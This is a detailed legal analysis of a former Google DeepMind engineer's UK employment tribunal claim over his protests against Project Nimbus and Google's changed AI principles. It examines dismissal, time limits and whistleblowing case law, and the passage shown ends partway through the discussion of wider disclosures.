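# The DeepMind engineer's tribunal claim against Google: whistleblowing and belief discrimination under UK employment law

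## What the engineer claims and what Google disputes

In May 2026 the Guardian and other news outlets reported that a former research engineer at Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, had taken Google to an employment tribunal, the court that first hears employment claims in Great Britain. The engineer, who has kept his name private, says he lost his job in autumn 2025 for protesting inside the company against its work for Israel's military. He claims unfair dismissal, whistleblowing detriment (being disadvantaged at work for reporting wrongdoing) and discrimination because of his belief that no one should be complicit in war crimes. Google disputes his account and reportedly concluded that he had resigned.

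Almost everything important in the case is still untested. As of 6 December 2026, there was no news of a hearing, a written defence or a ruling. The engineer and Google disagree even about whether it dismissed him. Even if the tribunal accepts his account of the facts, he also needs it to accept some unusual legal arguments, for instance that a flyer handed to colleagues can count as whistleblowing, or that a company's alleged help to a foreign army is the kind of wrong that whistleblowing law covers.

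### From the AI principles to the end of the job

The engineer objected to Project Nimbus, the $1.2 billion cloud contract that Google and Amazon signed with Israel in 2021, and to a change that Google made to its AI principles in February 2025.

Google first published those principles in 2018, after staff protested against its part in a Pentagon project that explored using AI to help weapons systems identify targets. They set out seven general objectives and a list of applications that Google promised not to pursue. The list covered weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, surveillance technology "violating internationally accepted norms", and technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Google said in the same post that it would still work with governments and militaries in many other areas, including cybersecurity, training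 and recruitment.

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced these commitments with three broad tenets, on innovation, responsible development and collaboration. It dropped its pledges on weapons and surveillance, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). In Google's announcement, *Responsible AI*, DeepMind's chief Demis Hassabis and his colleague James Manyika pointed to a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. They said like-minded companies and governments should build AI that, among other things, "supports national security". They kept a commitment to stay consistent with international law and human rights, and to assess in each case whether the benefits substantially outweigh the risks.

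The engineer's two complaints have different legal weight. Google signed the Nimbus contract while the weapons pledge still stood, so the 2025 change did not make the contract possible. A company is also generally free to rewrite its own principles, so criticism of the change is a weak basis for a whistleblowing claim. The worker has to point to a wrong on a statutory list, such as a crime or a breach of a legal obligation. An allegation that Google is helping an army commit genocide does at least concern law-breaking. The strength of his whistleblowing claim may therefore depend a good deal on how much of what he wrote was about Israel and how much was about the principles.

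Foxglove, the campaign group that supports his claim, gives the fullest account of his protest in its press notice *Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower*. It says he questioned Google's support for Israel's forces on internal discussion forums, by email and in flyers. The flyers he distributed in DeepMind's London offices included the lines "Google provides military AI to forces committing genocide" and "Is your paycheck worth this?", according to IBTimes UK's *Google Accused of Retaliation After Reportedly Sacking Employee*. In emails to colleagues he criticised the change to the principles and urged them to consider unionising. NDTV, summarising the Guardian's story, names the union as United Tech and Allied Workers, part of the Communication Workers Union.

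He also took part in a petition, signed by several hundred colleagues, asking Google to restore the old ban. Google's human resources department then called him in. Foxglove says the meetings left him with "the strong impression" that the company discouraged any communication criticising the new principles or linking Google UK to the war in Gaza. He went on to distribute more flyers and posters, after which his employment ended.

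The order of these events is uncertain. NDTV places the emails after the flyers, while Foxglove lists forum posts, emails and flyers together, and none of the reports dates any of the steps that came before he left. This matters because a whistleblowing claim has to connect particular communications with a particular response. A tribunal would want to know which messages his managers had seen when they called him in, and what else he had done by the time he left.

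### Where the accounts part

Reports that are broadly on the engineer's side also differ on some of the main points. Computer Weekly's *Google AI engineer claims dismissal for opposing tech sales to Israel* gives much the same account as the Foxglove notice but differs in several details.

| Point | The engineer's side, as reported | Google's public position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How the job ended | Google dismissed him; he denies that he resigned | It concluded that he had resigned, according to the Guardian's story as NDTV summarises it |
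| When it ended | October 2025 (Foxglove); September 2025 (Computer Weekly); September (NDTV, from the Guardian) | No date given |
| His part in the petition | He helped organise it (Foxglove); he signed it (Computer Weekly) | No specific comment |
| The warning, if there was one | Meetings with human resources (Foxglove); one meeting with human resources (Computer Weekly); meetings with a manager (NDTV) | No specific comment |
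| Why it ended | His protest and his belief | It would not dismiss anyone for sharing opinions in line with company policies |

The disagreement over whether the engineer resigned is the most serious, because a claim for unfair dismissal requires a dismissal. Public sources don't show what he said or did that Google took for a resignation. It could have been a letter, a remark in a meeting, or something much more ambiguous, and the strength of Google's position depends heavily on which it was.

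The conflict over the date may be trivial. He could have received notice in September and left in October, though no report describes it that way. The date still needs to be settled because it determines when the time limit for claiming began to run.

Foxglove describes a "strong impression" from the meetings that the company discouraged something, which is much weaker than an instruction to stop. If human resources gave him a clear warning, he has a more definite act to complain of, and Google has a better argument that he knowingly disobeyed when he handed out more flyers. If managers only hinted, both arguments are weaker. Notes of the meetings, if anyone took them, could matter more than anything either side has published so far.

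A DeepMind spokesperson told Computer Weekly that the engineer's account "does not accurately reflect the facts" and that Google would not terminate an employee for sharing opinions or engaging in constructive debate in line with its policies, but declined to comment further. Because that assurance is limited to conduct in line with company policy, Google could still argue that his flyers or emails fell outside it, though it has not publicly identified a policy that he broke. Google could make this argument alongside the one that he resigned, since an employer may argue that a worker resigned and, in case the tribunal disagrees, that it had a fair reason to dismiss him.

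In October 2026 Google gave the BBC a more general assurance, in response to other staff who had left over its military contracts. A spokesperson said staff could safely raise concerns through dedicated channels and that Google had strict policies against retaliation, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of the BBC's report. Google may well ask why the engineer used flyers when those channels existed. He may answer that management had already discouraged him from speaking.

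Some evidence about the atmosphere inside DeepMind comes from Sofia Liguori, another research engineer in London, who resigned in October 2026. She returned from maternity leave in August 2025, shortly before the engineer lost his job, and began sharing news articles about Project Nimbus on internal channels. She told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that posts containing the word "genocide" were removed on the ground that they broke internal rules against "aggressive language".

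If her account is right, the engineer could use it to argue that Google was suppressing a subject, and Google could use it to argue that it applied a rule about tone to everyone. She worked on a sustainability team and describes her own treatment, so her account is at most background to his case. Breese also reports that a Google executive told UK staff in early November 2026 that the company would not enforce its non-disparagement clause against people who criticise it after leaving. That may make other former colleagues more willing to talk.

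Nearly all the detail so far comes from the engineer and the people helping him. Foxglove supports the claim, and the law firm Leigh Day represents him. The Computer Weekly article carries the same statements from Foxglove's co-executive director, Rosa Curling, and from his lawyer, Michael Newman, so its agreement with Foxglove on many points is not independent confirmation. The Guardian spoke to the engineer himself, who is of Palestinian heritage and said his job had once been "a childhood dream", but it did not provide a second witness to the meetings. Only his side has given an account of what human resources told him.

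Neither the engineer's claim form nor Google's formal response is public, so every description of what he has pleaded is second-hand. Tribunals publish their judgments online but do not routinely publish claim forms or responses.

### The three heads of claim

A dismissal is automatically unfair if its only or main reason is a protected disclosure, the statutory term for whistleblowing that meets the law's conditions. It is unfair in the ordinary sense if the employer had no fair reason, or if dismissing the worker fell outside the range of responses open to a reasonable employer. The press reports mention only "unfair dismissal", but Foxglove adds that the engineer argues his dismissal broke the legal protection for whistleblowers. This suggests that he relies on the automatic form, perhaps with the ordinary form as a fallback.

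The claim for whistleblowing detriment concerns disadvantages at work, such as a warning or a threat. The most obvious example in the reported facts is the engineer's meetings with human resources. Foxglove summarises his case as an attempt to alert "colleagues and management" to Google's failure to meet a legal obligation, under international law, to prevent genocide. Much will depend on whether he alerted management, because the flyers were reportedly addressed to colleagues, and whistleblowers usually gain protection by making a disclosure to their employer.

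He bases the discrimination claim on his belief that no one should be complicit in war crimes. Unlike the whistleblowing claim, it does not require him to show that he disclosed any information. But the tribunal would have to accept that the law protects his belief and that Google acted because of it. According to reports, the belief concerns war crimes, while the flyers accused Israel's forces of genocide and criticised Google for supplying them. He would have to show that the flyers expressed this belief rather than a related political opinion about one war.

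None of the reports mentions a separate legal claim over his appeal to colleagues to join a union, although British law separately protects workers from dismissal for union activities. On 5 May 2026, DeepMind staff in the UK asked Google to recognise two unions, after a vote in which 98% of the Communication Workers Union's members there backed the move. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that their demands included a return to the pledge on weapons and surveillance and a right to refuse work on moral grounds. Google declined voluntary recognition but offered talks through the conciliation service Acas, according to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*. These events came months after the engineer left, so they cannot explain why he lost his job, but they do show that his demand about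 the principles had support among his colleagues.

### The tribunal and the questions before it

An employment tribunal hears the witnesses, finds the facts and applies the law to them. Either side can appeal on a point of law to the Employment Appeal Tribunal (EAT), and from there, with permission, to the Court of Appeal and finally the Supreme Court. Tribunals must follow the rulings of all three. Newman calls this "an important case", but a win for the engineer at first instance would not bind other tribunals.

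The law comes mainly from the Employment Rights Act 1996, which covers unfair dismissal and whistleblowing, and the Equality Act 2010, which forbids discrimination because of religion or philosophical belief. The tribunal decides disputed facts on the balance of probabilities, meaning it accepts the version that is more likely than not to be true. This is a much lower standard than the near-certainty required in a criminal court.

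Before the hearing the parties normally agree a list of issues, the document that states what the tribunal must decide, including the exact wording of the belief. The whistleblowing claims could fail while the belief claim succeeds, or the reverse. On the facts reported so far, the questions would probably run in this order:

1. Did Google dismiss him or did he resign, and did he bring his claims in time?
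2. Did his posts, emails and flyers give his employer information, or only opinion and accusation?
3. Did he reasonably believe that the information tended to show a wrong on the statutory list, and that disclosing it was in the public interest? Can helping a genocide abroad be such a wrong?
4. If he did make a protected disclosure, was it behind his treatment by human resources, and was it the only or main reason he lost his job?
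5. Does the law protect the belief that no one should be complicit in war crimes?
6. If it does, did Google act because of the belief, or because of the way he expressed it?
7. If Google dismissed him for some other reason, was the dismissal unfair all the same, and what could he recover on each claim?

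## Was he dismissed, and did he claim in time?

A tribunal would probably consider these two points first, because either could end much of the case before it heard any argument about Gaza. If the engineer resigned freely, his claims for ordinary and automatically unfair dismissal both fail. He could still complain about how Google treated him while he worked there, for instance in the meetings with human resources, but the case would no longer be about the loss of his job, and any compensation would presumably be much smaller.

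Because Google disputes that it dismissed him, he has to prove that it did, on the balance of probabilities. If the tribunal can't decide between the two accounts, he loses on that issue.

### Resignation or dismissal

The main guidance comes from *R Omar v Epping Forest District Citizens Advice*, an Employment Appeal Tribunal ruling by Judge Stout (2023). Omar, a supervisor at an advice charity, swore at his manager during an argument in February 2020 and, by the charity's account, gave a month's notice. The charity said he had done much the same twice earlier that month, and that his manager had told him to calm down. The chief executive met them both that afternoon. Two days later, according to Omar, she told him that the manager could no longer work with him and that his resignation would stand.

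The employment tribunal held that he had resigned. Stout sent the case back for a fresh hearing, largely because the tribunal had not established what words he used, how he seemed when he said them, or what happened in the two later meetings. Hugh Collins, writing on the UK Labour Law Blog (2024), gives the same reason for the appeal, that the tribunal had left crucial questions of fact unresolved.

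Stout's test is how a reasonable bystander in the recipient's position would understand the words. For a resignation, the recipient is the employer. The bystander would have to conclude that the speaker really meant the words and was giving notice there and then, since an intention to leave later is not enough. The employee's private intention is irrelevant, and the employer's understanding is evidence but not decisive. One of Stout's reasons is that an opportunistic employer could otherwise use rash words to get rid of someone it had no fair ground to dismiss. Once either side has given effective notice, it cannot withdraw it unless the other agrees. In *Tony Nixon v Burslem Snooker Hall Ltd*, an employment tribunal later treated *Omar* as the leading authority.

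If the engineer wrote that he could not go on working for a company that helped Israel's forces, that would be a protest, perhaps a threat to leave, but it would be hard to read as notice. "I resign with effect from Friday" would be notice, and if he put it in writing he would struggle to argue that he had not meant it, because a written notice normally suggests some thought. Google reportedly "concluded" that he had resigned. A company with a signed resignation letter would not normally need to conclude this, so Google may have inferred it from something less clear. But this wording is weak evidence because the report is second-hand.

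Google might also have been honestly mistaken. Stout discusses *Willoughby v CF Capital*, a 2011 Court of Appeal case in which a manager wrote to an employee that her employment would end on 31 December 2008, because he wrongly assumed she would agree to become self-employed. When she objected, he told her she could carry on as before. The court held that the letter was a dismissal and that the company could not withdraw it. If Google wrote to confirm a resignation that the engineer had never given, and then stopped his work and pay, a tribunal could well find that Google had dismissed him, even if its mistake was honest.

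He would probably still count as dismissed if Google treated his continued leafleting as a decision to leave. As Stout notes, a fundamental breach does not end a contract until the other party accepts it. Google would therefore have ended the job by accepting his breach, and the dispute would then be about its reasons for doing so.

### If he did say or sign something

Tribunals treat even a clear resignation as a dismissal if the employee resigns because his employer threatened to dismiss him otherwise. In *Sheffield v Oxford Controls* (1979), the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that there is no dismissal if the employee finally decides to resign because he is content with the terms offered, such as a payoff. A similar issue arose in *Omar*, where Stout thought that Omar's agreement to put his resignation in writing would look very different if the chief executive had already dismissed him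 and then "jostled" him into it.

Nothing reported so far suggests that Google gave the engineer such an ultimatum.

He could also argue constructive dismissal, which applies when an employee resigns because his employer has behaved so badly that he is entitled to leave without notice. He would have to show that Google fundamentally breached his contract, that he left at least partly because of the breach, and that he had not acted in the meantime as though he accepted it. Employees usually allege a breach of the duty, which courts read into every employment contract, not to destroy the trust between employer and employee without proper cause. A "strong impression" that the company disliked his messages seems weak support for that claim, and an explicit threat made because he had reported wrongdoing would be much stronger.

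A claimant may plead constructive dismissal as a fallback, as Omar did at first. But the engineer's main account is that he did not resign, so he would find it difficult to give evidence about why he resigned. The first tribunal in *Omar* rejected the fallback because Omar had not based his case on leaving in response to a fundamental breach.

### What would settle it

Much of this should depend on a few documents. The most important is whatever Google took to be the resignation, whether an email, a form or a note of something he said. The next most important are the letter or message that ended his employment, the reason human resources recorded, the record of when he lost access to Google's systems, and what his managers wrote to each other that week. In *Omar*, the employee's barrister argued that an internal email complaining about Omar "threatening his resignation and then taking it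 back" showed that the charity had not thought he was leaving.

The engineer's case would be much stronger if he sent a message within a day or two saying that he had not resigned, and weaker if he stayed silent for weeks. Stout set no cut-off for such evidence, but thought that the later it came, the more likely it was to show a change of mind. The engineer's statement to Foxglove that Google "fired" him adds little, because he made it to the group supporting his claim, after the dispute had begun.

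### The three-month limit

An unfair dismissal claim must reach the tribunal within three months beginning with the "effective date of termination", under section 111 of the Employment Rights Act 1996. Acas' *Employment tribunal time limits* describes this as three months minus one day. The same basic period applies to discrimination and whistleblowing detriment claims, but it starts with the act he complains of. An internal grievance or appeal does not pause this period.

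Notice partly determines whether the time limit for his claim runs from September or October 2025. Under section 97 of the Act, quoted in Employment Cases Update's *Little v Richmond Pharmacology Ltd*, employment that is ended with notice ends when the notice expires. If Google gave him notice in September and it ran out in October, the time limit runs from October. If Google ended the job at once in September and paid him in place of notice, it runs from September, even if the money covered October. If Google dismissed him by letter without notice, time starts when he read the letter or had a reasonable chance to, under the Supreme Court ruling reported in Employment Cases Update's *Gisda Cyf v Barratt* (2010). The same date determines his length of service, which matters for ordinary unfair dismissal.

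Before filing, he had to notify Acas, which offers to help the two sides settle. This pauses the three-month time limit, but only if he notified Acas before the limit ran out. Thompsons Solicitors' *In sequence* explains how to calculate the new deadline under the Employment Appeal Tribunal's decision in *Luton Borough Council v Haque*. The days from the day after he notifies Acas to the day he receives its certificate do not count towards the three months. If the new deadline would fall within a month after he receives the certificate, he has until one month after receiving it.

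The pause can now be longer, because the maximum conciliation period rises from six weeks to twelve for anyone who submits the Acas form on or after 1 December 2025, according to Irwin Mitchell's *1 December 2025* (2025). Halborns' *Acas early conciliation extended to 12 weeks* adds that the maximum stays at six weeks for anyone who started earlier, and that either side can still end conciliation at any time. The engineer's deadline therefore depends partly on whether he went to Acas before 1 December.

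The table uses the last day of each month as the date his job ended and assumes conciliation ran its full length. The dates could move by a day or so, depending on when the certificate arrived.

| | Job ended 30 September 2025 | Job ended 31 October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic limit, with no conciliation | 29 December 2025 | 30 January 2026 |
| Contacted Acas on 30 November (six weeks) | 11 February 2026 | 13 March 2026 |
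| Contacted Acas on 1 December (twelve weeks) | 23 March 2026 | 24 April 2026 |
| Contacted Acas on the last possible day (twelve weeks) | 23 April 2026 | 24 May 2026 |

The bottom-left figure assumes that he is dismissed on 30 September and contacts Acas on 29 December, the last day of the basic three-month limit. Conciliation lasts twelve weeks and ends with a certificate on 23 March. He has no time left from the basic limit, so he relies on the extra month, which ends on 23 April. If he instead contacts Acas on 30 January, the certificate comes on 24 April and the deadline for the claim is 24 May.

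The reports' disagreement over when his job ended could matter only if he filed within a window of about a month. On the most generous assumptions, a claim filed by 23 April was in time whether his job ended on 30 September or 31 October. A claim filed from 24 April to 24 May was in time only if his job ended on 31 October, and any later claim was out of time on either date. If he went to Acas sooner than those assumptions allow, the window falls earlier.

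None of the reports gives his filing date. He may have filed months before the publicity in May 2026, in which case the September and October dates probably make no difference. If he filed in May, his claim would be in time only if the late October date is right and he contacted Acas almost as late as possible. The tribunal can check this quickly, because it has the date of the claim and the Acas certificate records the dates of conciliation.

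Interim relief, an order that can keep a whistleblower's pay going until the hearing, has a much shorter deadline, which Acas gives as seven days. There are no reports that he applied for it.

### Why the new six-month limit does not help him

The Employment Rights Act 2025 extends the time limit for most tribunal claims from three months to six. According to Blake Morgan's *Employment Rights Act 2025 October 2026 implementation dates confirmed*, the longer limit covers only acts on or after 1 October 2026. If someone complains of a series of acts, the longer limit applies only if the last one falls on or after that date. Manuela de Castro, a solicitor at didlaw, writes that events wholly before 1 October 2026 keep the three-month limit.

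The engineer's job ended about a year too early for him to benefit, unless Google did something further to him after 1 October 2026 that formed part of the same series. No one has reported any such act.

### Complaints about the earlier meetings

Claims about the meetings with human resources have their own time limits, which depend partly on whether he resigned. The meetings took place at an unreported point between February 2025, when Google changed its principles, and the end of his job. If they happened in the spring or early summer, the basic three-month limit expired before he left.

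The Equality Act treats conduct that extends over a period as done at the end of that period. He could argue that the meetings and the dismissal were parts of one continuing effort to silence him, so the time limit ran only from the dismissal. If the tribunal finds that he resigned freely, the time limit would instead run from the final meeting, or from whatever else Google did to him before he left. That earlier start could put even the complaints that do not depend on a dismissal out of time.

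The whistleblowing provisions have a comparable rule for a series of similar acts. It may help him less, because the 1996 Act mostly treats the dismissal of employees separately from other detriments. Google could therefore object to his counting the dismissal as the last act in the series.

### If a claim is late

For unfair dismissal and whistleblowing detriment, he would have to show that it was "not reasonably practicable" to claim in time, and that he then filed within a further reasonable period. This is a strict test. In *Meaker v Cyxtera Technology UK Ltd*, where an employee disputed the date his employment had ended, Judge Auerbach (2023) upheld the tribunal's finding that the employee could reasonably have claimed in time, and the unfair dismissal claim failed. So if the engineer's lawyers counted from October and the tribunal decides on September, an honest disagreement about the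 date may not excuse a late claim. Under this test, tribunals also generally hold claimants responsible for their solicitors' mistakes.

For discrimination claims, the tribunal can extend the deadline by whatever period it thinks "just and equitable". It looks at the length of the delay, the reason for it, and whether it has made the claim harder to defend, for example because memories have faded. It is also less inclined to blame a claimant for his lawyer's error. The engineer would have no right to an extension, but he would have a reasonable argument for one if the delay was a few weeks and the main documents were intact. A slightly late filing could therefore leave him with only the belief claim.

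## Did his flyers, emails and posts give information to his employer?

Whistleblowing law covers the engineer only if he passed on information to someone the law allows. Each of his known communications may fall short on either the information or the recipient. He gave the flyers, which carried his most serious accusation, to colleagues. The petition was addressed to the company, but it was about Google's AI principles and may not have passed on information.

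### How much fact an accusation needs

For several years tribunals relied on a distinction between information and allegations that the EAT drew in *Cavendish Munro v Geduld*, reported in 2010. Geduld, a director of an insurance broker, was dismissed after his solicitors wrote to his fellow directors complaining in very general terms about how they had treated him. The EAT held that the letter stated his position and gave no information. It gave the example of a hospital worker who says that nobody has cleaned the wards for two weeks and that needles were lying around yesterday, which is information, whereas "You are not complying with Health and Safety requirements" is only an allegation.

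Some tribunals took this to mean that every statement had to be either information or an allegation. In *Kilraine v London Borough of Wandsworth* (2018), Lord Justice Sales held in the Court of Appeal that a statement can be both. Karen Kilraine had complained in a letter of "numerous incidents of inappropriate behaviour towards me", and the employment tribunal rejected the letter because it made allegations. Sales held that this was the wrong reason, and that a statement needs "sufficient factual content and specificity" to be capable of showing one of the wrongs on the statutory list. Kilraine still lost. As the EAT judge had pointed out, without the word "inappropriate" her sentence contained nothing specific.

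Sales accepted that context can supply missing facts. If a hospital worker takes his manager to a ward, points at the needles and makes the same general complaint about health and safety, he has given information, because the manager can see what he means. But a claimant who relies on context has to explain it in his claim form and evidence, so that the employer can dispute it.

Two barristers, Lewis and Bowers (2018), argue in *Whistling to no avail* that this approach is still too narrow. They point out that people often raise an alarm in general terms and expect a chance to explain. In their view, even a bare warning conveys that the worker holds a certain belief, and the tribunal should focus on whether he could reasonably think the warning tended to show wrongdoing. They cite *Western Union v Anastasiou*, where the EAT accepted that a salesman gave information when he estimated that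 his employer had a 30% chance of meeting a target.

This reading would help the engineer, who could present his flyers as the start of a conversation that Google cut short, but a tribunal has to follow *Kilraine*. Anastasiou also had inside knowledge of the sales project, whereas nothing reported so far suggests that the engineer worked on Project Nimbus.

### The flyers

"Google provides military AI to forces committing genocide" is less specific than the statement about dirty wards but more specific than the general complaint about health and safety. It identifies a supplier, a type of product and a type of customer. Even without the words "committing genocide", it states a fact, that Google supplies military AI to armed forces, which is more than Kilraine's sentence did. But supplying an army is not in itself unlawful, and the part of the line that alleges a wrong is the least detailed.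 The line mentions no contract, date or use of the technology.

Google would also dispute the factual part. According to Breese, it has described its work with Israel as "not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads". The line could still be information if Google disputed it. Sales noted that even the statement about the wards would also be an allegation if the hospital denied it.

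The engineer's best argument is probably that, in context, the flyer referred staff to facts they already knew, much as the hospital worker pointed at the needles. DeepMind staff in 2025 presumably knew which forces he meant, and many must have heard of Nimbus. He would have to plead this context, and ideally show that people were discussing the contract in the same offices at the time.

The flyers may also have said more than the two lines reporters quoted. According to Breese, training documents leaked in 2022 showed that Israeli ministries, including the Ministry of Defence, could use Google's tools for face detection and object tracking. A flyer that repeated this would be much more likely to pass the information test.

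The flyer's question, "Is your paycheck worth this?", gives no information by itself. In *Dray Simpson v Cantor Fitzgerald Europe* (2020), a Court of Appeal case, Simpson, who sold bonds at an investment bank, relied on 37 separate communications and lost on all of them. In one, he had asked whether "the following information" raised any issues, and the judges thought the tribunal might have been too strict in dismissing it as a query. So a question can introduce information, but any facts on the flyer are in its other line. Google might use the question as evidence that the engineer was appealing to his colleagues' consciences and not reporting a wrong.

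### The emails and forum posts

Even if the emails about the AI principles were specific and true, they might not qualify as whistleblowing, because a company is generally free to change its own principles.

Kilraine lost another part of her case on a similar point. She had emailed human resources about how her manager responded when she raised a safeguarding problem at a school. The Court of Appeal agreed that the email contained enough fact. But one unsupportive response did not tend to show that the council had breached the legal duty she had come to rely on, which was to have proper safeguarding arrangements.

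The engineer's emails would help his claim more if they linked the change in the principles to a specific supply of technology that he thought was unlawful. None of the reports describes them that way.

The forum posts are the hardest to assess, because neither side has published them. A post that summarised what Google had sold to Israel's Ministry of Defence, and what the ministry had reportedly done with it, would probably contain enough fact to count as information. If he only posted links to news stories, the result is less certain. Simpson sent colleagues links about fraud cases elsewhere in finance, and later said this was his indirect way of telling them they were breaking the rules. The tribunal called it "cryptic in the extreme". An article about Google's own contract would be far more direct than Simpson's links.

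A link also failed in the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Argence-Lafon v Ark Syndicate Management Limited* (2025). Argence-Lafon, an insurance underwriter, suspected that an oil company's claim for a failed well was fraudulent. The employment tribunal accepted his early warnings as protected disclosures, even though he never used the word "fraudulent", because his managers understood what he meant. It did not accept a link he sent ten months later to a Financial Times article about a corruption trial involving the same company. By then two firms of loss adjusters had disagreed with his theory, so this was not a general ruling against links. The case still suggests that the engineer needs to show what he said about any article he posted and how it related to Google's conduct.

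### Reading several messages together

A tribunal can treat several messages together as a disclosure even if none would qualify alone. The usual example is *Norbrook Laboratories v Shaw*, which the Court of Appeal described in *Simpson*. During the snow of 2010, a manager emailed his company's health and safety manager to ask whether it had a policy on driving in snow. Later that morning he wrote that his team was under pressure to keep driving and that it was dangerous. A week later he told human resources that he knew the danger from driving through the snow himself. The first email was only an enquiry, but the tribunal could treat all three messages together as a disclosure that his team was at risk. The judges in *Simpson* called this "no more than common sense" and said that whether to combine messages is generally a question of fact.

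If the engineer set out the details of the Nimbus contract in a forum post and then handed out a flyer on the same subject, a tribunal could use the post to supply details missing from the flyer. This would be harder if months passed between them or if different people saw them.

He may also want to combine the messages about Gaza with those about the AI principles. Google could say these were separate campaigns. He could answer that his meetings with human resources left him with the same impression about both.

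*Norbrook* shows how an earlier message can add facts to a later one, but all three emails in that case went to departments acting for the employer. The case does not show that a flyer for colleagues becomes a disclosure to the employer because a manager had read a forum post.

The engineer also has to say exactly which messages should be read together. Kilraine argued that her letter was part of a longer series of complaints, but her lawyers never identified the earlier facts meant to support it, and the Court of Appeal refused to search for them. Simpson's list of issues had 92 subparagraphs about his disclosures, and the tribunal still found his evidence vague. A few dated messages, each quoted in full, would probably help the engineer more than a long history of his protest.

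Under section 43L(3) of the Employment Rights Act 1996, bringing information to the attention of someone who already knows it counts as a "disclosure". Google would therefore have a weak objection if it argued that the engineer told nobody anything new because the Nimbus contract had been public since 2021. He could make a disclosure by reminding a manager of the contract, which Google itself had signed, as long as he included enough factual detail.

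### Is a colleague the employer?

Section 43C of the Employment Rights Act 1996 covers a disclosure that a worker makes "to his employer", whether or not he uses an official procedure. A company receives information through people, but section 43C does not specify which people count as the employer. The law firm MFMac's *External investigation auditor was "employer" for whistleblowing purposes* (2025) says that senior staff and human resources generally do. Whether an ordinary colleague counts is much more doubtful.

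Neither *Argence-Lafon* nor *Simpson* settles whether telling colleagues counts as telling the employer. Argence-Lafon first voiced his suspicions to his whole team, and the tribunal accepted this as a protected disclosure, but the head of the team was present. Simpson claimed to have raised concerns with the traders on his desk. The tribunal found that he had not, so it did not need to decide whether traders were suitable recipients.

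The engineer could argue that section 43C refers to the employer, not managers, and that a company's staff are part of the company. Google could reply that the law exists to get information to people who can act on it. Lewis and Bowers quote Lord Borrie, who promoted the original whistleblowing bill, telling Parliament that it would help alert those responsible for malpractice to a concern so that they could investigate. Most research engineers at DeepMind presumably had no power to investigate a cloud contract with Israel.

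Google seems to have the better argument here. The engineer's own supporters describe his audience in much the same way, which doesn't help him. Rosa Curling of Foxglove said he "tried to alert his colleagues".

He would have a stronger case if he also gave flyers to managers or put posters where they worked, because he could then say he was addressing management along with everyone else. If human resources saw a flyer only because a colleague complained and handed it over, it is hard to argue that he disclosed anything to them.

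### The meetings, the forums and the petition

His meetings with human resources may have been his best opportunity to make a protected disclosure, because the department was acting for Google. The reports describe the impression he took from the meetings, but not what he said in them. Even a short spoken statement could qualify if he explained what he thought Google was supplying and why he thought it was unlawful. If he mostly listened, or argued only about his right to hand out flyers, he may have disclosed nothing.

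The tribunal would need to know who could read the forum posts and who did. A post that executives could see is closer to Argence-Lafon's remarks at the team meeting than to a flyer on a colleague's desk. A reply from a manager would be good evidence that someone acting for Google had read the claimant's post. So would a deletion like the ones Sofia Liguori described, if a person acting for Google made it, because that person had presumably read the post. Deletion by an automatic filter would be much weaker evidence.

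The petition is easier to treat as a communication to his employer, since it called on Google to reverse its decision. But a request to restore a policy gives little information about a breach of the law, unless the petition contained more than has been reported.

The Act also lets a worker make a disclosure to someone other than his employer if he reasonably believes that the wrong is mainly that person's conduct or legal responsibility. This could matter if one company in the Google group employed the engineer and another signed the Nimbus contract. Telling the second company would then count as well, but this rule would not make his colleagues valid recipients.

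### Procedures that the employer has authorised

Section 43C(2) covers a disclosure to an outsider if the worker makes it under a procedure the employer has authorised him to use. In July 2025, the EAT read this generously in *Chase v Northern Housing Consortium*. Chase, a procurement director, had alleged that her employer was misusing public money. The employer appointed an external auditor to investigate, and she told the auditor more. The employment tribunal held that this further disclosure did not qualify, because the auditor had no responsibility within the organisation.

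The EAT disagreed. *Whistleblowing protection* (Berkshire, 2025) explains that the test is whether the employer had set up a procedure that it could expect workers to use for protected disclosures. The employer argued that a procedure counted only if the employer had authorised it specifically for that purpose. The EAT rejected this because employers could then avoid the law by outsourcing investigations. According to MFMac, the EAT ordered a different tribunal to rehear the whole case, partly because the first judgment was late and badly reasoned.

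A report through one of Google's dedicated channels for raising concerns would probably qualify under this test, even if an outside firm ran the channel. The engineer could argue that a post on an internal forum also counted, even if only colleagues read it, if Google ran the forum and could expect staff to report wrongdoing there. That argument goes well beyond *Chase*, where the auditor was already investigating Chase's own disclosures and was very likely to hear more. It would be much weaker for a general discussion board, and no coverage of the case mentions a Google procedure that would cover flyers.

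He would be safest pleading both parts of section 43C. At an earlier stage of *Kilraine v London Borough of Wandsworth*, Kilraine lost on one disclosure because she had argued it only under section 43C(2) and did not meet its requirements. The EAT would not let her switch to section 43C(1), although she might have been able to rely on it from the start.

### Wider disclosures under sections 43G and 43H

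If colleagues do not count as the employer, the flyers could still qualify under section 43G or 43H. These sections do not restrict who may receive the information, and whistleblowers typically need them when they go to the press. Both set stricter conditions than section 43C.

| | To the employer (43C) | Wider disclosure (43G) | Exceptionally serious wrong (43H) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief in the information | He reasonably believes it tends to show a listed wrong | He also reasonably believes that it, and any allegation in it, is substantially true | As for 43G |
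| Personal gain | No separate rule | Must not be his purpose | Must not be his purpose |
| Earlier step or risk | None | He has already told his employer or an official regulator much the same; or he reasonably expects to suffer for telling them; or no regulator covers the matter and he reasonably expects his employer to hide or destroy evidence | None |
| Seriousness | Any listed wrong | Any listed wrong, but more serious wrongs make disclosure more reasonable | The wrong must be exceptionally serious |
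| Reasonableness of telling these people | No separate test | Required | Required, with particular attention to who they are |

The timing of the flyers is important under section 43G because he distributed the last ones after his meetings with human resources. If he had told human resources substantially the same thing, he had already made the earlier disclosure to his employer. He could also argue that the meetings made him expect retaliation. But he would need to show that he feared retaliation for telling Google about the wrongdoing, and the reported discouragement may have been about spreading criticism among staff. Google would probably point to its dedicated channels for raising concerns.

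The first flyers are harder to fit in, because he had not yet had the meetings. He would need an earlier disclosure to a manager, perhaps on a forum, or some other reason to fear retaliation. More than 90 Google workers signed a letter against Nimbus in October 2021 but stayed anonymous "because we fear retaliation", according to Computer Weekly. Their fear is weak evidence of what he could reasonably expect four years later.

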